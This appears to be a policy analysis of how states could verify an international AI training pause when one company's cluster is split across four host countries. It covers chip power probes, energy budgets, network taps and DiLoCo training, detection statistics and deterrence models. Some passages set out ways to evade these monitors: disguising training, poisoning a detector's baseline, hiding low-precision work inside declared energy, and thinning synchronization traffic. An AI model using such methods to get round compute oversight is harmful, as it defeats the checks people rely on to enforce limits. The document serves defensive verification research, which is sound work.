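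Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, and detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time. They detected the fourth, which mixed LoRA fine-tuning with inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. This rose to at least 98 percent when they added a check for the dip in power during each optimizer update. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. But someone has to install and protect the probes, and Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require the monitor to be on site continuously.

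A monitor can also check whether a chip is doing its declared work, without trying to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 while it served a small model and while it was idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, even though it had no examples of training to learn from. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

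This method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second samples of declared work. When he added 18 samples of training, the method no longer detected a hidden run at all, and nothing in its later behavior showed that it had failed. He therefore recommends witnessing the recordings and regularly testing the monitor with known training. D's inspectors could do both if they had access to the floor.

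An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The work might be forbidden training or a physics simulation that someone forgot to report. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, where inspectors ask questions before accusing anyone. He tested only one chip and one small model. A real site might serve dozens of models, and the operator would have to declare each type of work and let the monitor record it.

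### Why total power is a poor measure of computing

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that calculating how much electricity the declared work should take and treating the rest as suspicious sets only a weak limit on covert computing, because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia A100 chips, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. An operation on 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.51 picojoules.

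A cheater can declare ordinary 16-bit work, do it as cheaply as possible, and spend the energy saved on secret 8-bit work. The limit on this is:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in cost per operation + spread in overhead energy) ÷ cost per hidden operation

A declared operation can use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a spread of 1.09. A hidden operation uses 0.51, so each declared operation could hide about two of them, before counting any savings on overhead. The chip also needs spare time to run them. The most work could be hidden when declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity. The hidden work could then equal 116 percent of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, because the hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This is a theoretical limit, but in an actual test the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity.

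The ceiling on hidden work falls to 34 percent if the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own chips and knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, but no method of observing that speed is ready for use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead, the ceiling falls to 5.9 percent. If that figure also applied to the 180,000 H100s in D, the operator could still use the equivalent of more than 10,000 chips for hidden work.

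### What D could swear to

If the site in D were shut down, D could provide strong evidence of the shutdown. It could open the breakers at the substation, confirm that no private power plant was running, and attest that no training took place there while the power was off. Other states could use satellites to check for waste heat. D would also need to count the chips, since the owner might use the shutdown to move some of them elsewhere.

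A "dark" site would have to be switched off, not just idle, because an idle site draws enough power to train on some of its chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* puts idle power use at 20 to 25 percent of a site's maximum, or about 50 to 60 megawatts in this case. If the operator switched off most of the chips, that power could run around 40,000 H100s at full speed, which could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement in less than a day.

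If the site went on serving customers at full power, D could vouch for much less. It could say from its own records that the site was using 250 megawatts and that deliveries matched the declaration. With a fast meter on the supply cable, it could also say that it had seen no sign of a large training run in the usual synchronized form, but it couldn't rule out training. High power use wouldn't prove that inference was using all of the chips' capacity, because inference often has to wait for data from memory, which leaves arithmetic units free for other work.

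With a probe on every chip, D might be able to say that almost all of the site's work matched the declaration. Baker and colleagues think that narrow margins of error may require one probe per chip, or 180,000 at this site, though one per server rack would give a rougher picture. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, 180,000 probes would produce about 20,000 false alarms an hour. D would therefore have to look for alarms on many chips at once. A large training run should cause these, but D might miss a small one.

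A resident inspector from an international body could use the same probes and get the same results. But as host, D controls the supply cable, the customs post and the building permits, and the operator can't expel it. Hosting therefore mainly makes access more secure, and adds little to what a well-equipped inspector could see.

### A monitor can also be a spy

The operator has good reason to fear such secure access. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models and to reconstruct users' text. A probe that D installs to detect training might also help D steal the model.

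*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between transparency and security. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each needs to see enough to know that the other isn't cheating. If the same information helps a rival find targets or weaknesses, the state that reveals it becomes less secure. An agreement is possible only when some level of monitoring can prove compliance without threatening security, and for many weapons no such level exists.

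Split custody makes this harder because the host gets more than information. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, a Lawfare article (Shah and Feldman, 2026), describes the danger in commercial data centers where several companies rent space. More than 90 percent of the world's public data centers work this way, and they hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company might train a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant. Local contractors constantly replace servers, so a technician could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part. Flaws in shared software sometimes let one tenant see another's work.

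Shah and Feldman don't describe an actual theft of a model by these means, so their case rests on how easy it would be. But a host could do everything a tenant could, and could also recruit the technicians and license the building. Shah and Feldman also find that the rules for preventing such theft are weak. In 2024, the US proposed making cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI, and a January 2025 rule covered the storage of model weights. Both efforts have effectively been abandoned, and US regulators have less power over data centers abroad. A split-custody agreement would therefore need its own security rules.

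Brookings adds that an overseas host, even a close ally, may not need to spy, because its laws may let it force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. In D, the laws that let inspectors into the building might also let the government demand the model. A host could also threaten to cut off a site during an unrelated dispute, and moving to another country would be slow and expensive. Brookings wants governments to decide which work can go in which countries and on what terms, but it doesn't conclude that these risks rule out foreign sites.

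Some of the danger is beyond the host's control. Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings. A company that places a quarter of its cluster in D also depends on D's air defenses and relations with its neighbors.

### Seeing less, or seeing together

One response is to use instruments that collect only what the monitor needs. A meter that takes two readings a second from a whole building should reveal much less about a model than a probe that takes ten million a second from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's method worked almost as well when they cut their sampling rate 256-fold, so a slower probe might be enough, but they didn't test what a spy could still learn from the slower readings.

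The operator also needs to know that the instrument has no hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that all the parties use the same simple, open design, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample of them. The operator could limit how much data leaves the building, and the monitor could protect its devices with tamper-evident cases. Baker and colleagues admit that these precautions would be difficult. Most operators would probably already accept slow meters, but these meters can't settle the harder cases.

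Both sides could send sensitive data to a jointly verified computing facility. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the operator controls the space around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and allows out only an agreed amount of information. The verifier could rerun a sample of the declared work there and report whether the results matched, without taking the model away.

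In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose that sample after the fact. Network taps would record a digital fingerprint of everything that entered or left the data center, and an auditor could later demand the original data for checking at the facility. They designed the equipment to work without a processor that both sides trust, and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration device.

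*Verification for International AI Governance* considers putting such a facility in a neutral location, which a country like D could offer. D would be a less threatening host because it wouldn't need to see the data. But the facility would have to be secure against both A and B. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order," and nobody could build it in the first days of a sudden pause.

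Choussat and Khoja (2026), who proposed whole-lab inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments worry too much about these secrets. Employees move between companies and share ideas on internal message boards, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. If rivals can already learn most of what they want, letting inspectors in exposes little more. By the same argument, hosting would also be less dangerous.

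The argument that secrets leak anyway is more convincing for research ideas than for model weights. A researcher can take an idea to a new job in their head, but weights are huge files that a company can guard much more closely. A rival that steals them can run the model immediately, even under a pause, because the pause still allows inference. The host would also still have the chips, even if every secret had already leaked.

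## What does network traffic reveal about a run?

Network traffic can show quite reliably whether several sites are training one large model synchronously, because they would have to exchange very large updates every few seconds. It is weaker evidence when the sites rarely exchange updates, and it can't show what a single site is training on its own.

### How sites train one model together

In data-parallel training, the standard method, every site works out an update from its own batch of examples at each step. The sites exchange these updates, called gradients, average them, and apply the average to their copies of the model. No site can begin the next step until all have finished the current one. In a Google DeepMind paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) point out that one slow or broken group of machines therefore holds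 up the whole run.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, removes most of this waiting. Each site trains alone for many steps and then reports only how far its weights have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these movements:

shared change = average over all sites of (weights now − weights at the last exchange)

Each site applies the shared change to the model, with some momentum carried over from earlier exchanges, and continues training from the result. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic 100-fold. The original DiLoCo experiments went as far as 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

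A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues, so traffic flows steadily instead of in occasional bursts. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets the sites run at different speeds. Each site sends its fragments to a central synchronizer, which combines whatever has arrived and sends back the result. In Douillard and colleagues' tests with eight groups of chips, Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of standard training and matched its quality on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

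This design would weaken a host's position. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, so it could be in a fifth country that has no AI chips, and the sites would rarely need to contact each other directly. If D disconnected its site, the run would lose a quarter of its chips, but the other three sites would keep training.

Training can become less efficient when groups of chips exchange updates infrequently. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can beat standard training with a few groups, but uses computing less efficiently as the number of groups or the number of steps between exchanges increases. Epoch AI estimates that using eight groups instead of one is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computing, and extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single site. On the same extrapolation, four sites would need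 about 30 percent more, which a company breaking a pause might accept.

### The largest runs so far

Companies publish little about their largest runs across several sites. NVIDIA describes training Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 chips divided between two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. The run kept over 96 percent of its single-site speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had earlier forecast that four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska would form a gigawatt training cluster by 2026. Three of the campuses are about 15 miles apart, and the fourth is about 50 miles away. This cluster would use as much power as the four-country cluster, but within one country.

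Other groups train over the ordinary internet with far fewer chips. The largest model trained this way appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and came out in March 2026. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, reports that about 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each trained it on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026), the participants trained for about 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold.

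By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is tiny for a leading developer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale in July 2026. But this run's total is almost half of the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and the run used only about 160 chips.

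Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will this decade, mainly because small developers would struggle to gather enough chips. It is more optimistic about bandwidth. A company with clusters in four countries would already have the chips, so it would only need to solve the bandwidth problem.

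### How much data the sites must send

The traffic from each site depends on the size of the model and the time between exchanges:

average traffic = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ seconds between exchanges

An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, is 2 terabytes. If the sites exchange updates every 10 seconds, each has to send an average of 0.2 terabytes (1.6 terabits) a second. If they exchange them every 1,000 seconds, the average falls to 16 gigabits a second. Each site also receives about as much as it sends.

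The site in D also has customer traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya uses figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to estimate that 256 chips serving a chatbot produce 385,000 tokens a second. Each token is about 250 bytes, mostly formatting, so the chips send 0.77 gigabits a second. At that rate, 180,000 H100s would send customers about 540 gigabits a second.

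| Exchange of a trillion-parameter update | Data per exchange | Average traffic sent by each site | Compared with customer traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 2 terabytes | 1,600 gigabits a second | About three times as much |
| Every 1,000 seconds | 2 terabytes | 16 gigabits a second | 3 percent |
| Every 1,000 seconds, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 27 gigabytes | 0.22 gigabits a second | 0.04 percent |

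The last row assumes that Covenant-72B's compression, measured against 4-byte values, would work for a model 14 times as large, which nobody seems to have shown publicly.

Network traffic grows in proportion to the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Each uncompressed update would be 144 terabytes, and even exchanging one every 1,000 seconds would average more than a terabit per second. Traffic volume is therefore better evidence about the very largest models than about those just above a low limit.

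### What a drop in traffic proves

If A's company was exchanging updates every 10 seconds before the pause, the hosts would have seen about three times as much traffic as customers could account for. Once that traffic stops, the run can't be continuing in its old form, because without the exchanges the four copies would become separate models, each training on a quarter of the examples. The hosts could detect the change within seconds with equipment on their own territory, provided they had found every cable.

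But the company could restart the run with less frequent exchanges. The run's traffic might then be only 3 percent of customer traffic, and a host that measured only total traffic could easily miss it, because customer demand varies by more than that during a day.

A host can learn more from where the data goes. Customer traffic goes to many users, and most of it is outbound. Synchronization traffic goes to a few other sites, or to one synchronizer, and is about equal in both directions. Sites may also send each other large files for permitted reasons. For example, copying a finished trillion-parameter model takes the same 2 terabytes as one exchange. But a finished model doesn't change, so a site has no obvious need for a new copy every 17 minutes.

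Repeated copies would also be a sign of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer then trains it to favor the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts is inference, so three of the sites could do only inference while the fourth updated the weights. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, which used more than 800 machines to train an existing model further. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those doing the training. The attempts are text and would look much like customer traffic, but the machines generating them need new weights every few steps.

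Hosts could limit the traffic instead of trying to interpret it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside so slow that they could carry text but not gradients. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

A single limit for the whole building would be much weaker than a limit on each group of chips. A site with 540 gigabits a second for its customers could send a 2-terabyte update in 30 seconds, whereas a group of 128 chips with its share of that capacity would need more than 11 hours. Compression would shorten the group's transfer, but by Epoch AI's extrapolation, training across the 1,400 groups in D would take about four times as much computing. Scher and colleagues include such limits in their draft agreement, and think measuring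 bandwidth from outside a data center gives "some clues" about its work, but not enough assurance on its own.

### Comparing records from both ends

Under split custody, when the site in A sends data to the site in B, the two governments can compare records of the transfer, a check that no host can make alone. Each government can have its own tap at its end of the cable. The tap records the time and size of every piece of data, along with a hash, a digital fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any of the data changes.

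If a transfer appears only on A's list, the data may have gone somewhere else, or B's tap may have missed it. If it appears only on B's list, the data may have come from an unreported source. Either way, the governments know which cable and minute to ask about. A can't safely falsify its own list, because it would have to match the list B controls. If both sites were in A, foreign inspectors could still put a tap at each end, but A would control both buildings.

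The comparison works only if both taps hash the same data. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that is developing taps, lists options from the entire signal on the cable to just the content of each message. Routers rewrite some of the addressing information, so the governments would need to hash just the content. Encryption doesn't prevent this, as long as both taps record the same encrypted data.

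A match shows that both governments saw the same data, but not what the data was. A match on the link between A and C is also weak evidence, because C is A's ally and might agree to a false list. B can't check that link directly, since neither end is on B's territory.

### What encryption hides

Cankaya and colleagues expect data to be encrypted when it reaches a data center, so a host with a tap on the cable outside can't read it to tell whether it is a model update, a backup or a batch of customers' questions. The host can still see how much data passed, when, in which direction, and usually between which sites. Two terabytes going each way at regular intervals would be suspicious however well the company had encrypted them, especially if a power meter showed the chips pausing at the same moments. Streaming DiLoCo would make this pattern harder to detect, though it wouldn't reduce the total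 amount of data sent.

Monitors need the operator's help to read the content of the traffic. They could put the tap inside the building, beyond the gateway that decrypts incoming data. Or they could record the encrypted data and have the operator save the keys and release them to a checking facility once it has stopped using them.

Cankaya describes one serious exception. Some chips can keep the encryption keys in a sealed area that even the operator can't open, so nobody can later decrypt a recording of their traffic. Nvidia plans to extend this protection to more of its systems, but Google's and Amazon's own AI chips don't encrypt chip-to-chip connections.

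### From taps to a checking facility

Monitors may not need to read the traffic themselves. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a 2026 workshop in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits mostly agreed on a design for a first verification system. The operator would declare its work, taps and other add-on devices would collect evidence, and a secure facility would check the declaration against the evidence.

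In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the monitor receives only hashes, and the facility reruns a sample of the work. To protect the operator, the design also includes an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fiber. This lets the operator see everything the tap sends to the monitor and confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes.

The facility doesn't have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks will find at least one false record with this probability:

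1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 3,200 checks, the monitor would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. By the same formula, the monitor would need about 100 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding undeclared synchronization traffic that made up 3 percent of the records, and about 7,400 for the heavily compressed traffic in the table. Sampling could therefore find updates that are too small to stand out by volume.

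This only works if the facility can recognize a false record. Rerunning AI work doesn't always give the same result, and even a tiny difference produces a different hash. Baker and colleagues say research is still needed on the related problem of using the data passing between chips to establish that a cluster did only its declared work.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a software fault. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off a violation as a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

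Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices. Taps on the optical connections between chips would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent of that price. These taps would have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record in full.

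Prototypes were at an early stage in the summer of 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps with reruns of declared work on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test cluster of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Each project works within a single cluster, so neither tests comparing records across a border. Cankaya reports that China has essentially no community working on verifying AI treaties, although a Chinese host would have to trust the equipment as much as an American host would.

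Researchers working on network taps also found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. The standard requires encrypted network traffic, but the checking facility needs data it can read. If a company encrypted everything and kept no keys, the hosts could see only how much data was sent and when, but if it kept the keys, a thief could try to steal them.

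Cankaya says the group discussed workarounds but gives no details. Under split custody, any workaround would have to account for a rival government at one end of the cable. Even if the agreement let B's tap keep only hashes, B could secretly record all the encrypted traffic on its territory and wait for a chance to steal the keys. The operator would need to guard the keys for as long as the recorded data remained valuable.

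### Training within one site

Even perfect monitoring of the links between sites would miss training that stays within one site. If traffic on the links stops, the joint run has stopped, but the operator or a host could still train a separate model at one site. The updates would never leave the building and might not even cross a tap inside it. Cankaya notes that Google can connect more than 9,000 of its AI chips in a single unit, which could complete a whole frontier run without sending data to any other unit.

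One site could pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement within hours, and in 90 days it could perform about 5.6 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Without the other three sites, a run of a given size could still go ahead, but it would take about four times as long, which would give the other states more time to find it.

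Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to catch the results of secret work on their way out, and they acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent the work. This could be enough to deter A's company, which would have to get a finished model out of D before using it elsewhere. It would deter a host much less. If B took over the site on its territory and trained a model there, B would already have the model, and would also control the doors and the tap at its end of the cable.

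To detect such training, monitors would need evidence from inside the site, such as power readings or chip probes. They could also use the limits on small groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose, which would make it harder to train a large model within one building. If B were the suspect, someone else would have to run the equipment.

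## Do several hosts watching catch more than one would?

Several hosts catch more violations than a single host would only when a violation leaves traces in more than one country and the hosts have separate ways of detecting it. The hosts must also be willing to report it, and the violator's allies may not be. How much detection a pause needs depends on how quickly a secret project could overtake the others.

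### Who could see which violation

In a joint run, the company restarts the forbidden training across all four sites. In a local run, it trains at one site while the other three do permitted work. In a host's run, a government takes over the chips on its territory and trains a model for itself.

| Violation | Traces | Hosts that could notice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint run | Power use at every site, and synchronization traffic | All four | They may all rely on the company's records |
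| Local run | Power use and chip activity in one building | The host of that site | Nobody else has a meter there |
| Host's run | The same, in a building the violator controls | None except the violator | The other hosts see only their ends of the links |

A local run in C leaves no trace in B or D. The company also chooses where to train, so it would pick the host least likely to notice. If the four hosts would catch a local run 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time, the company faces a 20 percent chance of being caught, well below the 50 percent average. Splitting a cluster could therefore make local runs easier to hide than they would be at one well-watched site.

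When a host does the banned training itself, the party responsible for monitoring the chips is the one breaking the pause. If B takes over its 180,000 H100s, the other hosts can watch the links to B and little else. B could keep those links looking normal by continuing permitted work on some of the chips while training on the rest. Locks built into the chips might not hold for long. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns against relying on any control built into hardware once a great power has unrestricted physical access to it.

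The company would probably notice first, when it lost access to its own machines. The other hosts might also be able to act without proving what B was doing. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and B would commit one by cutting off its meter readings or turning inspectors away. Neither safeguard works if a host and the company cheat together, as A and its own company might, because the company would keep its access and A would keep sending readings from meters it controls. The best remaining source of information might be an insider. Scher and colleagues expect that some people working on a secret run would themselves fear superintelligence and might report the run.

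### What extra hosts add to detection

Nobody has measured how often a host would catch a joint run, so these figures are illustrative. If each of four hosts has a 50 percent chance of catching one in time, and their chances are independent, the formula for random checks of records gives a probability of 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent, that at least one of them catches it. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the same calculation for two checks, which a cheater evades 20 percent and 5 percent of the time. If the checks are independent, the cheater evades both only 1 percent of the time.

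The hosts could easily share a weakness. They might all compare their readings with the company's own logs, or all use a meter that the company has learned to fool. Suppose a shared weakness makes all four hosts miss the same 40 percent of joint runs. Each host can still catch half of all joint runs by catching five out of six of the rest. But however many hosts share that weakness, together they can't catch more than 60 percent.

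| Number of hosts | Joint run, independent hosts | Joint run, all blind in 40 percent of cases | Local run | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% | 50% | 19% |

Extra hosts elsewhere don't improve the chance of catching a local run. The last column assumes that each host raises a false alarm in 5 percent of review periods. With four hosts, at least one raises a false alarm in about 19 percent of periods.

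That matters because real violations may be rare. If a joint run happens in one review period out of 20, four independent hosts would produce nearly four false alarms for every true one. If governments waited until two hosts raised the alarm, false alarms would fall to 1.4 percent of periods, but the hosts would catch only 69 percent of joint runs. They would also miss almost every local run, since only one host could see it. A single host's alarm should therefore be enough to trigger a closer look, such as the challenge inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, even if it isn't enough for sanctions.

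Hosts would do better to share their raw readings than only their verdicts. If the four meters have independent, normally distributed random errors, averaging the readings halves the typical error. An alarm set on the average could then catch 95 percent of joint runs, with false alarms in only 5 percent of periods. Four separate alarms would catch about the same share of joint runs but raise roughly four times as many false alarms. Averaging would dilute the evidence of local runs, however, and the combined alarm would catch only about a fifth of them, so each host would still need to check its own site separately.

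Adding monitors can also change how people behave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons. One fault can defeat all the guards at once (common-mode error), each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel better protected may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three.

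All three could affect hosts. D might cut its inspection budget because B is watching closely, or governments might accept larger sites because four states are monitoring them. These are reasons to design the monitoring carefully, but they don't show that one host is better than four. Similarly, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, cites interviews suggesting that extra security measures had harmful side effects at some US plants, but says that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

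### Whether a host would report what it saw

The 94 percent figure also holds only if every host reports what it finds. A might want its own company to succeed, and C might expect a share of the resulting model. D has no stake in the race but could lose a 250-megawatt investment if the company moved elsewhere. Suppose A reports nothing, C reports a tenth of what it finds, D reports half, and B reports everything. The chance that anyone reports a joint run falls from 94 to 64 percent, and most of that remaining chance comes from B.

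Even a state that wants an agreement to survive may hide another state's violation. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, model a state that learns of a violation and must decide whether to tell the others. Publicity can make the violator stop, but if it doesn't, other states may break the rules too because they feel threatened or conclude that few states are complying. The informed state therefore keeps quiet when it expects the violator to continue and others to follow.

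Carnegie and Carson tested this on 13 cases of states seeking nuclear weapons, using declassified US documents. The United States publicized eight and concealed five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, US officials doubted that they could reverse the program and feared that others would respond with programs of their own. By 1969, Washington had concluded that Israel had a weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." The pattern fits the model in every case, though Carnegie and Carson say the United States also had other reasons to conceal Pakistan's program.

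On this reasoning, hosts would be more willing to report a joint run than a run by one host. They could stop a joint run by switching off their own sites, so publicity would probably work. But D couldn't make B give up chips B had already taken, and might fear that an announcement would end the pause. A rival differs from the United States in those nuclear cases because it is also the state under threat. If A discovered a secret run in B, it might say nothing and start one of its own.

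States sometimes want to report a violation but can't without revealing how they found it. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can help by receiving such intelligence, acting on it and keeping it secret. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also says that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control, though it creates risks for the agencies that provide it and the organizations that receive it. Hosts have an advantage here, because if everyone knows that B has an approved meter on its supply cable, B reveals no secret by publishing the readings.

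### Which hosts others would believe

B has the strongest motive to report A's company, but it also has a motive to lie, because a false accusation could hold up permitted work or give B an excuse to seize the site. B can rely on its own analysis, but it needs to convince other states if it wants them to join in sanctions.

*A model of expertise* (2001), an economics paper, considers a decision-maker who consults perfectly informed experts, each of whom wants to influence the decision. Consulting two experts instead of one never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. If opposing experts can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth. By this logic, adding C to A would tell outsiders nothing new, but adding B would help. Unlike the experts in the model, real hosts are not perfectly informed, but they have physical evidence.

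The most credible mix would therefore include both rivals and a neutral host that doesn't depend on the company for much of its income. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, similarly inspect each other's nuclear sites. A report would be most credible when it went against the reporter's interests, for example if C reported A's company. If B made an accusation, D's confirmation would count for more than C's denial.

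Two Cold War commissions suggest that balanced membership isn't enough. After the 1954 Geneva Accords, Canada, Poland and India supervised the ceasefire in Vietnam, with Canada expected to favor the South, Poland the North, and India neither. The commission could prove violations in the South but couldn't inspect the North well enough to prove any there. The South and the United States then used the North's suspected violations to justify their own. In Korea, each side chose two of the four states that monitored the armistice. The US-led command made their inspectors leave South Korean ports in 1956 because Washington believed North Korea was evading inspection and rearming. Under split custody, too, a host that opens its site fully will look worse than one that hides its violations, so the hosts need equal access as well as balanced loyalties.

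False accusations would be harder to make if every host used meters that all the parties had tested, because B couldn't blame a strange reading on A's equipment. Hosts could also commit to their readings before a dispute began. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes cryptographic escrow, in which a state hands over a sealed digital record that it can open later but can't change. If B sealed its readings every hour, it couldn't invent evidence after deciding to make an accusation, though it could still tamper with the meter beforehand.

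If all four meters had the same design, one trick could fool them all. The parties could agree on what to measure and how to record it, but use at least two independently built designs at each site. They could also keep some tests secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends this for evaluating AI models, where a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

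### How quickly a report must come

Wagman (2026), who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman thinks the aim should be to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that states choose to comply. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a way to estimate how much monitoring that would take and how long it would work.

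Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind in AI. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must detect this and restart before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months rather than six because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes.

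The response window shrinks even if both countries comply. They keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power and makes the same progress in less time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after 12 months of the pause, but only 5.7 months after 24.

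Each country compares four outcomes. In the main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each, before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1.0. A secret advance that the rival doesn't answer is worth 3.2, while waiting as the rival advances is worth 0.6. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month and the response window is *w* months, the chance of catching a secret advance in time is:

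1 − e^(−*mw*)

A country that gets caught cheating ends up in an open race. Compared with keeping to the pause, it gains 0.7 if cheating works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 percent chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. This requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. But each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, and won't spend more than that on monitoring. Monitoring costs 27 times *m*, so *m* can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month.

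Both conditions hold as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. In the example, the follower's window falls below that after month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. That date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long the leader takes to restart after a finding.

| Cost of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
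|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the main example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

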